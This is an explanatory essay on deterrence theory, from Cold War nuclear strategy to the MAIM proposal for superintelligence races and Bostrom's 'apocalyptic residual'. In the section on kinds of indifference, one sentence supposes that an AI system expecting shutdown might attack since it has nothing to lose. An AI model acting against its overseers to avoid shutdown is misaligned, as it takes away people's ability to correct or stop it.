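# Deterrence and attackers who do not fear retaliation

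## What deterrence is and what it requires

Deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by making the would-be attacker expect to lose more than it gains. Coleman's encyclopedia article *Deterrence* begins with the everyday examples of children who behave for fear of a scolding and would-be criminals who hold back for fear of punishment. The most studied case is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough nuclear weapons to ruin the other and never went to war with each other. According to the political scientist Frank Zagare, one school of theorists credits that peace to parity between the two sides combined with the enormous cost of a war.

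A common claim is that what restrained the nuclear rivals will not restrain an attacker who does not care about retaliation, or whom nobody can find. President George W. Bush made this claim less than nine months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Graduation Speech at West Point*, Bush (2002) granted that the Cold War strategies still applied in some cases, but said that deterrence "means nothing against shadowy terrorist networks with no nation or citizens to defend". Such a network may present two separate difficulties, since it may be hard to find and it may own nothing that retaliation can destroy. Either can occur without the other. Police may learn a suicide attacker's name within the hour but have nobody left to punish, while a hacker with a house, savings and a career may stay anonymous for years. AI systems raise both difficulties because an AI system has no territory and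 can exist in many copies.

### Deterrence, defence and compellence

Around 1960, the American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence from defence. According to Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Snyder held that deterrence works on an enemy's intentions, whereas defence reduces the enemy's capability to do damage. The same wall can defend a country by stopping an invading army and deter an invasion by persuading the army to stay at home.

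In "The Diplomacy of Violence", the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes force from the threat of pain. Force works on weeds and floods as well as armies, because it only has to be stronger than what it meets. The threat of pain works only on someone who can suffer or has something to lose, and who understands which behaviour will bring the pain on. A threat of damage is therefore useless against a vehicle with nobody in it. Prisons can both confine criminals and frighten people out of crime. Their success at confinement is measured by how many criminals they hold, but a prison that deters crime well needs to hold few.

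*The Art of Commitment*, the book's next chapter, also separates deterrence from compellence, Schelling's word for using threats to make an actor do something rather than refrain. The difference is mostly in who has to act. A deterrer makes its preparations, such as laying a minefield, and then waits, preferably for ever, leaving the next move to the other side. A compeller has to start something and keep it up until the other side gives in, so it needs to set a deadline and settle questions such as how far the other side must withdraw. Stopping an activity already under way (Schelling's examples include blockade, subversion and "electronic disturbance") is much like compellence. Many victims of hacking are in that position, because they discover the intruder only once it is inside the network.

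Compliance is also easier to see when a threat is meant to make a country act than when it is meant to stop a country from acting. After the crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union could not pretend that it had meant to take its missiles out of Cuba anyway. But it never had to admit that NATO, the Western military alliance, had kept it out of Western Europe, and Schelling conceded that no one can be sure NATO did. When deterrence succeeds, the only evidence is the absence of an attack, which weakens every claim about how well deterrence has worked, including the claim that it worked during the Cold War.

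### Punishment and denial

Deterrence can make an attacker expect to end up worse off in two ways, and the field still uses Snyder's names for them. Deterrence by punishment means preventing an attack by threatening to hurt the attacker afterwards. Deterrence by denial means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it will probably fail. Snyder was contrasting nuclear retaliation with forces that could stop an enemy from taking ground, but the terms also apply to a bank, which can deter robbers by punishment through the threat of jail and by denial through a good vault.

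Yamashita, drawing on a 1959 monograph by Snyder, compares deterrence by punishment with deterrence by denial. Punishment threatens great damage but is generally unlikely to be carried out, because a state will hesitate to use such destructive weapons, especially when the enemy can answer in kind. Denial threatens less damage but is more likely to be carried out. An attacker can also estimate its losses from denial fairly easily, using official information about the forces it would meet, whereas the damage from nuclear punishment is very hard to calculate.

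Denial and punishment overlap. Snyder himself thought that nobody could draw an absolutely sharp line between them, and *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs*, a journal article on denial, attributes part of the concept's ambiguity to that overlap. Denial also differs from defence, although the same troops may provide both. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) points out that the power to deny influences an attacker's calculation before an attack and also helps to fend off the attack itself.

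A defence that cannot win but can make victory painful for the attacker is a hard case. In Schelling's example, the Swiss of the fifteenth century earned their reputation partly by how they lost battles. Like punishment, this kind of resistance hurts the attacker, but it does so during the attack itself, so the defender does not have to identify the attacker or decide later to retaliate. That makes it more useful than punishment against an attacker who expects to disappear afterwards.

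### Credibility and assurance

A threat of punishment has already failed by the time the victim has to carry it out. Killing a hundred million people after a surprise attack does nothing to stop that attack, as Schelling noted, and it may provoke another. So the attacker has reason to doubt that the victim would retaliate. Credibility is the attacker's belief that the victim would carry out the threatened retaliation.

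Some threats are credible without effort. Schelling wrote that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. His remedy for doubtful threats was commitment, which means arranging matters so that backing down becomes impossible or ruinous. A general who burns the bridge behind his own troops, for example, shows the enemy that his soldiers cannot retreat. A victim that expects more attacks also has a reason to retaliate after an attack has happened. Retaliation turns the attack into a loss, which discourages the same attacker, and others who are watching, from attacking in the future.

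Recklessness can make a threat credible, just as commitment can. Schelling took his example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives walks freely past the London police. He explains that they leave him alone because he carries explosives and they believe he would set them off. His recklessness makes him hard to threaten and also makes his own threats easy to believe. An attacker who really does not fear death has the same advantage in any bargaining before the attack.

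A deterrent threat also carries an implied promise, called assurance, that an actor who refrains will not be punished. "One more step and I shoot" can stop a man only if he thinks he will be safe standing still. Schelling thought that deterrers tend to forget this promise because it usually goes unspoken. In a crisis without assurance, a state that expects to be attacked whatever it does has a reason to strike first and quickly, which is what the threat was meant to prevent.

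### The deterrence inequality

A simple inequality, the deterrence inequality, brings these pieces together. An actor attacks when

sB − arC − k > V

On the left, s is the chance that the attack succeeds, and B is the value of success to the attacker. a is the chance that someone identifies the attacker, r is the chance that retaliation follows identification, and C is the loss that retaliation inflicts. k is what the attacker loses by making the attempt, whatever the outcome. On the right, V is the value of refraining. Every letter stands for the attacker's own estimate, which may be wrong. Ankersen's *Deterrence Is Always about Information* quotes a definition by the political scientist Joseph Nye in which deterrence likewise depends on making people *believe* that the costs will exceed the benefit.

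In this example, an attack has an even chance of success, and success is worth 100 to the attacker. The attacker expects a 90 per cent chance of being identified and, if identified, an 80 per cent chance of retaliation, which would subtract 100. The attempt itself subtracts 5, and refraining changes nothing, so V = 0. The expected gain is 0.5 × 100 = 50 and the expected punishment is 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72. The left side is therefore 50 − 72 − 5 = −27, which is less than V, so the attacker refrains. The table changes one value at a time. All the numbers are illustrative.

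| Change from the base case | Left side | V | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 − 72 − 5 = −27 | 0 | Refrains |
| a = 0.1: the attacker expects to stay hidden | 50 − 8 − 5 = +37 | 0 | Attacks |
| C = 0: retaliation costs the attacker nothing it cares about | 50 − 0 − 5 = +45 | 0 | Attacks |
| r = 0.1: the attacker doubts that retaliation will come | 50 − 9 − 5 = +36 | 0 | Attacks |
| V = −30: the attacker expects harm even if it refrains | 50 − 72 − 5 = −27 | −30 | Attacks |

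The hidden attacker and the indifferent attacker have similar totals but require different remedies. Better detection can deter the hidden attacker, which refrains once a reaches about 0.56 with everything else as in the base case. A harsher threat could in principle make up for poor detection, but at a = 0.1 the retaliation would have to cost about 563 instead of 100, and Snyder's comparison gives reason to expect r to fall as C rises. Neither remedy affects an attacker for whom C is zero, because detection and resolve are multiplied by C. Deterring that attacker requires changing s, B, k or V, and denial works by lowering s.

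An older formula shows why success and punishment should be considered separately. Alexander George, another American political scientist, proposed that deterrence is likely to hold when p(C + R) > (1 − p)B. In his notation, as Yamashita gives it, p is the probability of retaliation, C the aggressor's costs, R the damage it risks and B its benefit. In this formula, the attacker gets the benefit only if there is no retaliation. That is reasonable for a state that hopes to keep conquered land, but an attacker who only wants to kill or destroy can get the whole benefit even if retaliation follows.

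Taken term by term, the deterrence inequality yields five conditions for deterrence by punishment:

1. The attacker is identifiable, and knows it (a). A government can sometimes settle the matter in advance, as President Kennedy did in October 1962 when he announced that the United States would regard any nuclear missile launched from Cuba as a Soviet attack.
2. The attacker values something that retaliation can reach (C).
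3. The retaliator survives the attack with the means to answer it (r). Where success consists in disarming the victim, r falls as s rises.
4. The attacker believes the threat (r again).
5. The attacker expects to be safe if it refrains (V), an expectation that false blame can spoil as well as aggression can.

Cold War strategists usually worked with a shorter list. In Yamashita's summary, a state needs enough military capability, the will to use it, and a way to make the opponent recognise both. Strategists could leave the other requirements unstated because they assumed the opponent was a known state with cities to lose. Those requirements are in doubt against the attackers who worried Bush.

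### What the inequality leaves out

Misperception is the easiest omission to correct, since the letters already stand for beliefs, which can be wrong. But the inequality has no term for whether the target received the threat. Before the Cuban crisis, the United States had warned against installing weapons on the island. The Soviet Union went ahead, and Schelling concluded that some part of the warning was unclear or lacked credibility. He also made the more basic point that a threat cannot work, however large C may be, if the target cannot hear it, understand it or control himself.

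Anger also fits this calculation badly. One can count revenge as part of B, as the satisfaction of hurting an enemy, which Schelling listed among the few satisfactions that war offers. This preserves the calculation but may rule out a deal. Coercion depends on finding an outcome that both sides prefer to the threatened one, and no such outcome exists if each side most wants the other to suffer. The victim's anger can help deterrence, because an attacker who expects a furious response need not wonder whether retaliation would be rational.

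The inequality also assumes that an actor is a single decision-maker. Chains of command, factions and individual careers all shape a government's decisions, so a threat may persuade people who cannot act on it. Schelling judged that some of Hitler's generals could be coerced but Hitler could not, and the generals' plot against him failed. Conversely, a leader may take the threat seriously but have poor control over his subordinates. Some Cold War proposals would have loosened control on purpose, by delegating authority over nuclear weapons to field commanders so that the enemy would expect a bolder response. Such delegation may raise the enemy's estimate of r, but it also allows a commander to start an attack that his government, weighing the same consequences, would have refused.

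## What made nuclear deterrence between states stable

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually met all five conditions for deterrence by punishment, though never perfectly. They met some from the start, because each was a government with territory to lose, and met the others after years of engineering and negotiation.

### What the two rivals had in common

For most of the Cold War, only two states had arsenals large enough to ruin each other. Each could plan its forces and warnings around one opponent, and that opponent would have been the one obvious suspect in a massive nuclear attack. Their main weapons were ballistic missiles, which are hot at launch and fly along a calculable path, so satellites and radar could trace them to their origin in a way that was not possible for a bomb smuggled in by ship.

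Both governments ruled cities and factories that they could not move or hide, and their leaders wanted to stay alive and in power, so C, the loss from retaliation, was very large. Not attacking was also tolerable. Soviet leaders professed to believe that capitalism was historically bound to collapse, which gave them a reason to wait.

Communication was poor at first. During the Cuban crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The next year the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline.

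The United States and the Soviet Union also had time to learn. Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* describes how dangerous the early years were. In the 1950s American planners feared that a surprise attack would destroy their bombers on the ground, and as a stopgap they prepared to strike at the first sign that Moscow was about to attack. Soviet planners had the same fear for their own forces and adopted a similar doctrine in the 1960s. Talks on preventing surprise attack achieved little, but through them American strategists came to see that Moscow's fear of being attacked was a danger to Washington too, and that assurance was therefore necessary.

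### Wohlstetter and the second strike

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, thought that a state needed to be able to strike back after an attack to deter another nuclear power. He thought many politicians and commentators of the late 1950s confused this with the ability to strike first, and so believed that two nuclear powers would deter each other automatically. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958; published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1959) examined a journalist's claim that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. The claim assumes that the bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter estimated that each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it, even in a strong shelter at its own base.

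What deters an attacker is therefore the force that would be left after the attack, which Wohlstetter called a strike-second capability and later writers call a second-strike capability. He listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear:

1. It must operate year after year in peacetime, at a bearable cost and without serious accidents or false alarms.
2. It must survive the enemy's attack.
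3. Someone must decide to retaliate and get the order through.
4. The bombers or missiles must reach enemy territory.
5. They must get past its fighters and missile defences.
6. They must destroy their targets in spite of shelters and evacuation.

A force that is likely to clear each hurdle can still be unlikely to clear them all. If it had an independent 80 per cent chance of clearing each of the last five, it would clear all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The attacker could also choose when to attack and aim at the weakest hurdle.

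Wohlstetter did not accept that C was unlimited, either. The Soviet Union had recovered from more than 20 million deaths in the Second World War, so its government might consider a nuclear war survivable if it expected to lose fewer people. Striking first could also look like the smaller risk if that government faced a revolt spreading from its satellites into Russia or expected an American attack. In the deterrence inequality, V would then have fallen far enough to make an attack worthwhile.

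Vulnerable forces make both sides more afraid of a surprise attack. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether two rational players could drive each other towards war, each becoming more likely to strike because it fears the other will strike out of fear.

Submarines and hardened silos did most to remove the temptation to strike first. An enemy cannot aim at a submarine it cannot find, and although concrete silos are easy to find, an attacker has to land a warhead close to each one. Wohlstetter was writing before the first Polaris missile submarine went on patrol in 1960 and the first Minuteman silo missiles went on alert in 1962, and he warned against treating either system as a miracle. He expected Polaris to survive well but receive orders poorly, since an enemy could jam long-distance signals or destroy the communication centres. The Soviet Union later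 built equivalents of both systems.

Once both sides could retaliate after any attack, neither gained much by going first, and neither had to rush in a crisis. The two governments gradually came to see this condition, known as mutual assured destruction, as worth preserving. According to Kurita, arms controllers at the time considered inaccurate missiles stabilising because they were good only for hitting cities, and accurate missiles with several warheads destabilising because one missile might destroy several silos. They also considered missile defences destabilising, because these could protect an attacker from whatever retaliation remained. In 1972 the two governments agreed to limit such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

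### The threat that leaves something to chance

Secure forces on both sides deterred a nuclear first strike, but they weakened the threat of nuclear retaliation for anything less. A president who answered an invasion of West Germany by bombing the Soviet Union would have condemned American cities as well, so Soviet leaders had good reason to doubt that he would do it.

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, argued that a state that cannot believably threaten to start a nuclear war can still deter an opponent by taking steps that might lead to one against its wishes, through a false alarm, a panic or a local battle that gets out of hand. For example, if one of two people in a rowing boat threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other will not believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, it might capsize by accident, which gives the other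 a reason to row.

A simple version of Schelling's model gives the risk of war needed to deter an opponent. Let defiance be worth 1 to the opponent if no war follows, compliance 0, and war −X. If defiance leads to war with probability π, its expected value is (1 − π) − πX, which is below zero whenever π is greater than 1/(1 + X). When war is 99 times as bad as the prize is good, any risk above 1 per cent is enough to deter. A larger risk adds no deterrence and is worse for the threatener, because such a threat can start a war by accident even when the opponent complies.

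Schelling compared American troops in Europe to a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the danger of general war grew as an invader advanced. The troops had earlier seemed to be a single trip wire that would certainly set off such a war. He called deliberately creating this shared risk brinkmanship, and pictured the brink as a slope that gets steeper and more slippery, where nobody can be sure of his footing. The Cuban crisis is the usual example. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven’t got but one more day*, model it as a game of chicken that unfolds over time, with both sides practising brinkmanship. McDermott attributes part of the chance to the leaders, who differ in how much risk they tolerate and how well they control their emotions.

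The drawback of leaving a threat to chance is that the danger has to be real. A critic in History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* complains that this leaves the outcome to chance as well. A crisis that carries a 1 per cent risk of war each week carries a risk of about 10 per cent over ten weeks and 41 per cent over a year.

### The stability-instability paradox

In a 1965 essay that Kurita quotes, Glenn Snyder described another drawback of mutual vulnerability. He argued that if both sides know that neither can disarm the other with a first strike, they will be less inhibited about starting a conventional war. The idea that two states may feel freer to fight by other means when they feel safer from nuclear war is called the stability-instability paradox.

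Snyder was thinking of Europe, where the Soviet Union and its allies appeared to have the stronger conventional armies and NATO relied on the American threat of nuclear retaliation to deter an invasion. The growth of the Soviet nuclear arsenal made carrying out that threat suicidal, and Western governments worried that nothing would deter a conventional attack. Schelling's argument is a partial answer, because a conventional war between nuclear powers carries a risk of escalation that neither side can remove.

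The Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe, so the Cold War does not show how strong the stability-instability paradox is. But India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Pakistan, which had weaker conventional forces, had sent soldiers across the line of control. Kurita expects the same pattern today, with mutual vulnerability giving a dissatisfied but conventionally weak state room to act. The stronger state then looks for limited ways to hit back, and each round raises the danger of nuclear use.

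### Near misses and the people who handle the weapons

On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface near Cuba. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, and its crew could not tell whether war had begun. An officer on board later said that the captain ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, and that Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be travelling with them, helped to dissuade him. Historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

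On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then several more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He was right, but he could not have known it at the time. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. That November, NATO's exercise Able Archer rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and Soviet commanders put some of their aircraft on alert. Historians still dispute how alarmed the Soviet leadership was.

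Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted a nuclear war in 1962, and both were deterred from starting one, but this did not restrain an exhausted captain who thought the war might already have started. The political scientist Scott Sagan based his case against nuclear optimism on this kind of gap between what a state wants and what its organizations do. He debated the optimist Kenneth Waltz in a book they wrote together.

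Waltz thought that nuclear weapons make their owners cautious because even a few surviving warheads could do unbearable damage. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of a later edition of the book, quotes his claim that a small second-strike force is equivalent to a large one. He added that large conventional forces cannot be used against a nuclear power. If so, Snyder's paradox would seldom arise. On this view, peace between states might be easier to keep if more of them had nuclear weapons.

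Sagan replied that armed forces have routines and interests of their own. Officers may favour preventive war, neglect to protect the weapons that retaliation depends on, or follow a procedure that has become dangerous. During the Cuban crisis, the United States Air Force went ahead with a scheduled test launch of a long-range missile from a California base where other missiles were ready for war. Wohlstetter described a similar case. In the early 1950s, the air force decided to recall many of its bombers from overseas because the bases there were too exposed. A few years later, the United States arranged to station Thor and Jupiter missiles within easy reach of a Soviet attack, largely to reassure its allies.

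Waltz could answer that none of these mistakes led to a nuclear war. But his argument holds only if the few warheads survive a first strike, and Wohlstetter had shown how much work that takes. New nuclear states would have to do the same work, perhaps with less money and time.

### Did deterrence prevent a war?

The Soviet Union never attacked Western Europe, but this does not prove that American threats prevented an attack, since it may have been content with the territory it had won by 1945. Wohlstetter himself, writing with Stephen Prowse at the end of the Cold War, criticized theorists of stability for assuming that a state would attack mainly out of fear of being attacked. If that assumption was right, secure nuclear forces mostly removed a danger that vulnerable ones had created.

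The length of the peace is weaker evidence that deterrence was stable than it looks. Suppose the chance of nuclear war was the same every year from the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 to the fall of the Berlin Wall 40 years later. The peace would have had a 96 per cent chance of lasting if the yearly risk was 0.1 per cent, and a 67 per cent chance if it was 1 per cent. Forty peaceful years are therefore weak evidence for the lower risk over one ten times as high. They are strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10 per cent, which would have given the peace about a 1.5 per cent chance of lasting. Schelling made the point about single crises by comparing them to Russian roulette, where surviving one round does not show that the game is safe.

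The argument that luck kept deterrence stable rests on the near misses, whose outcomes owed little to anyone's strategy. Arkhipov might have been on another submarine, and another officer might have been on duty in Petrov's place. If either episode had ended differently, the same system of deterrence would now look like an obvious mistake.

Defenders of deterrence can reasonably answer that people decided what to do in 1962 and 1983 with the consequences in mind. The historian Marc Trachtenberg distrusts talk of impersonal forces carrying events out of control because it excuses the politicians who made the decisions, according to a roundtable published by RJISSF, an online forum on international security. Petrov later explained that he did not expect a real American attack to begin with so few missiles. His inference was sound because a small strike would have left the Soviet Union able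 to retaliate. Forces that can survive an attack also make it safer to wait when a warning is unclear. In 1960, the magazine introduction to Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* recommended such forces as protection against accidents and false alarms.

This answer works better for Petrov than for B-59, whose captain had no contact with his government and controlled a weapon he might lose by waiting. Mutual vulnerability very probably made a deliberate first strike unattractive to both governments, but it protected much less against a subordinate who misread the situation. Nobody knows how much of the peace was due to luck.

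### Deterring a race to superintelligence

The nuclear precedent has since become a model for AI policy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper argues that such a project threatens every rival, because a state that keeps control of the system may dominate the others, and a state that loses control may endanger everyone. It concludes that rivals will sabotage the project before it is finished, and that a state that expects this has less reason to begin. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

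"Superintelligence Strategy" describes an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattack and physical strikes on data centres to wider hostilities. To keep deterrence stable, it recommends that states make the ladder known, place data centres far from cities, accept inspections and refrain from fortifying their AI projects. The last recommendation follows the logic of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by deliberately leaving something valuable exposed.

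Most of this is deterrence by denial. Sabotage lowers s, the chance that the project succeeds, and only the wider hostilities would add punishment. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, checks the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence and finds several of them missing or doubtful:

| Condition | MIRI's objection |
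|---|---|
| Nobody can reach the goal without crossing the red line | AI progress is gradual, so a state can advance in steps too small to justify an attack |
| Rivals can monitor the line | Even developers cannot predict what their next model will be able to do |
| Rivals can state the line clearly | "Destabilizing" projects have no precise definition |
| The threatener is able to carry out the threat | Sabotage would probably delay a project, since developers can return to a saved version |
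| The threatener is willing to carry it out | Open attacks risk retaliation and escalation |
| The threatened cost exceeds the possible gain | A delay may not outweigh the prospect of world dominance |
| The target responds to costs and benefits | Fear of losing the race may lead governments to accept extreme risks |

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND add that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. If both outcomes are worth zero, a state will race whenever its chance of success, s, times the benefit of success, B, is greater than k, the loss from the attempt itself. When B is dominance over every rival, even a small chance of success may be enough.

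Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard. It depends on pre-emption, so it needs neither a second-strike capability nor attribution. The prospect of sabotage may deter a state even if it would never learn who was responsible. They argue that vague red lines can still work, as American warnings about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure do. They also expect fully automated AI research, their main example of a red line, to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. A state determined to race would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

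This answers the complaint about retaliation, but it makes the scheme depend even more on sabotage working. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could destroy the other's forces in a first strike, whereas MAIM requires each side to be able to destroy the other's projects. A government that sees a rival's data centres becoming harder to reach has a reason to attack early, as states with exposed bombers did in the 1950s. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might strike too soon or by mistake, but they blame the race itself and think that inspections and agreed escalation ladders would reduce the danger.

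Any forecast of whether governments would behave this way is guesswork. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers a case where the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to be left almost powerless if only the United States has superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will attack effectively enough to delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. The threat works only if all three happen, which has a probability of about 25 per cent on these figures. The individual figures are Delaney's own judgements.

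Hendrycks and colleagues expect mutual sabotage to restrain the intentions of rival states, but they consider terrorists and other rogue actors too unpredictable to restrain this way, so they propose limiting those actors' capabilities. Governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smuggling, and developers would protect their trained models from theft and build in safeguards against misuse. They cite the control of fissile material as the precedent for this part of the plan.

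## Kinds of indifference, and the few who cannot be deterred

"Superintelligence Strategy" sets terrorists aside as too unpredictable to deter, but even a perfectly predictable attacker may strike despite the threat of retaliation. An attacker may be ready to die, care about no punishment, want the victim to retaliate, expect ruin whether or not they attack, or wrongly expect to win. People often treat these five conditions as one when they say that an attacker has nothing to lose. Each changes a different part of the deterrence inequality, sB − arC − k > V, and leaves different threats effective.

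### Five ways to be undeterred

For an attacker who does not mind dying, death no longer counts towards C, the loss that retaliation inflicts, or, in a suicide attack, towards k, what the attacker gives up to make the attempt. Such an attacker may still fear the end of a movement, harm to relatives or decades in prison. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016), which classifies people who might want to destroy the world, points out that suicide bombers give up their own lives so that their group will survive. Harm to the group can therefore still matter to them.

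An attacker who does not mind any punishment has a C of zero. It is strictly indifferent to retaliation, because it makes the same choice whatever punishment it expects. It still wants the attack to succeed, so denial can work. It may also hesitate to use up a scarce weapon on a doubtful attempt, a loss counted in k.

Some attackers want retaliation because it serves their cause, for instance by bringing in recruits. C is then negative, so a and r multiply a gain, and better detection and firmer resolve make the attack more attractive. Denial may not be enough either, because even a failed attack can provoke the victim. The victim does better by becoming known for restraint or by responding in a way the attacker does not want, such as with a criminal trial instead of a war.

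An attacker with nothing left to lose may fear punishment as much as anyone. It attacks because it expects to suffer just as much if it refrains, so V, the value of refraining, is very low. A fugitive who already faces a life sentence is in this position, and an AI system that expected to be shut down anyway might be too. Harsher threats do little to deter such attackers, but assurance can help by raising V.

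An attacker that wrongly believes it will win overestimates s, or underestimates a and r. It values its life and property in the ordinary way, so both punishment and denial can deter it once it understands its real position.

The table applies each condition to the example from the first section, where the attack was worth −27 and the attacker refrained.

| Condition | Change from the base case | Left side | V | What would deter |
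|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not mind death | C = 40: only harm to others and to the cause counts | 50 − 29 − 5 = +16 | 0 | Raising C to about 63 by threatening what remains |
| Does not mind any punishment | C = 0 | 50 − 0 − 5 = +45 | 0 | Cutting s to 0.05 |
| Wants retaliation | C = −50 | 50 + 36 − 5 = +81 | 0 | Not retaliating, and also cutting s to 0.05 |
| Has nothing left to lose | V = −72 | 50 − 72 − 5 = −27 | −72 | Raising V to −27 by assurance |
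| Wrongly expects to win | s = 0.95 | 95 − 72 − 5 = +18 | 0 | Correcting s to 0.77 or less |

Denial has to be far stronger when an attacker does not care about punishment. Such an attacker refrains only when the chance of success is down to 5 per cent, whereas one who fully fears retaliation refrains even when it is 77 per cent.

None of these attackers has to be irrational, if being rational means choosing what serves one's aims given one's beliefs. A person can value a cause above life, hope for a war or expect ruin without any error in reasoning. Even a careful general can wrongly expect to win when his information is bad. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023), which asks whether terrorists could destroy humanity, mentions belief systems that look irrational to outsiders but lead consistently to a desire for Armageddon. Someone who holds such beliefs may still abandon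 a plan that is bound to fail.

### The apocalyptic residual

The best-known argument that deterrence cannot be enough comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human motives vary widely.
2. A few people would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.
3. Some future technology may be so destructive and so easy to use that a few such people are enough.
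4. Deterrence would then be inadequate, even if the police were certain to catch every culprit.

Bostrom calls the people in the second premise the apocalyptic residual. He defines devastating civilization as killing at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. He reasons that people are so diverse that, for almost any action, some fraction of them will choose it, however immoral or self-defeating it is. The motives he lists include ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity.

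That list includes people who could be deterred. An extortionist wants to live to collect the money, and a curious person may lose interest if prison is certain. The people whom no punishment would stop must therefore be fewer than the people with some motive to destroy.

For the third premise, Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. No single person could ruin civilization this way, but hundreds of people who had never met might each destroy a city. A weapon harder to make could be as dangerous if one use killed billions. To ruin civilization, the technology must therefore be either extremely easy to use and moderately harmful, or moderately easy to use and extremely harmful.

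Small individual chances of disaster add up quickly when many people have the means to cause one. Torres, in *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), imagines 500 people who each have a doomsday button and a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so within ten years is 99 per cent.

The conclusion follows from the deterrence inequality. If capture and punishment are certain, a and r both equal 1, but C is zero, so the product is still zero. Bostrom agrees that deterring would-be attackers makes good sense because it reduces their number, but it cannot reduce that number below the size of the residual. He leaves open whether such a technology will ever exist, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it will not.

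### One in a million

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any threat, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. He cites no survey or count for this figure. He relies on the law of large numbers and the assumption that a randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting this kind of destruction. The law implies that the number of such people is probably close to that chance times the population, but it doesn't establish how large the chance is.

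The danger from people who cannot be deterred depends on how much destruction technology lets one person cause. If one person in a billion could not be deterred, there would be about eight such people in the world, too few to destroy hundreds of cities one at a time. But if a single person could destroy everything, even a rate of one in ten billion would leave a 55 per cent chance that at least one person who could not be deterred was alive.

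The risk also depends on how many people can use the technology. Suppose it requires a skill that only 100,000 people have, and that these people are no more destructive than anyone else. If one person in a million belongs to the residual, there is about a 10 per cent chance that the group includes at least one such person. Bostrom therefore thinks that screening the staff of certain laboratories could help in the first years after a dangerous discovery, before the technology becomes easy enough for ordinary people to use.

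### Why halving the group would not halve the risk

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who cannot be deterred would reduce the risk from technologies of this kind by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. He suggests spreading the probability roughly evenly over orders of magnitude, so that the number needed is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100 or between 100 and 1,000.

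Suppose the residual has 8,000 members, and the number needed for a disaster is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 8,000. Cutting the group to 4,000 prevents disaster only if the number needed is more than 4,000. The probability of that is log 2 ÷ log 8,000 ≈ 0.30 ÷ 3.90, or about 8 per cent, so in the other 92 per cent of cases the remaining 4,000 people are still enough.

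This result holds only if the members of the residual can carry out their attacks. If each of the 8,000 had only a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 0.8 per cent, and halving the group would halve it to 0.4 per cent. So reducing the number of such people does much more good while destruction is still difficult than once it has become easy.

### Who would press the button

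To work out who might belong to such a group, Émile Torres asks who would press a button that killed everyone. According to Torres, a person who did so knowingly would have to accept their own death and be omnicidal, meaning they wanted every other human to die. This excludes most violent organizations. The Irish Republican Army, in Torres's example, could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. Governments generally want to keep governing, so most of them are excluded too.

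Torres sorts agents who might cause such a catastrophe into superintelligent machines, people with idiosyncratic motives, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Among people, the omnicidal motives fall into four main classes:

- **Apocalyptic belief.** Some believers think that the world must be destroyed in order to be saved. FJehn (2026), in *Who shapes global risk?*, a review of this literature, gives the example of James Ellison, an American militia leader who thought that a race war would bring the return of Christ.
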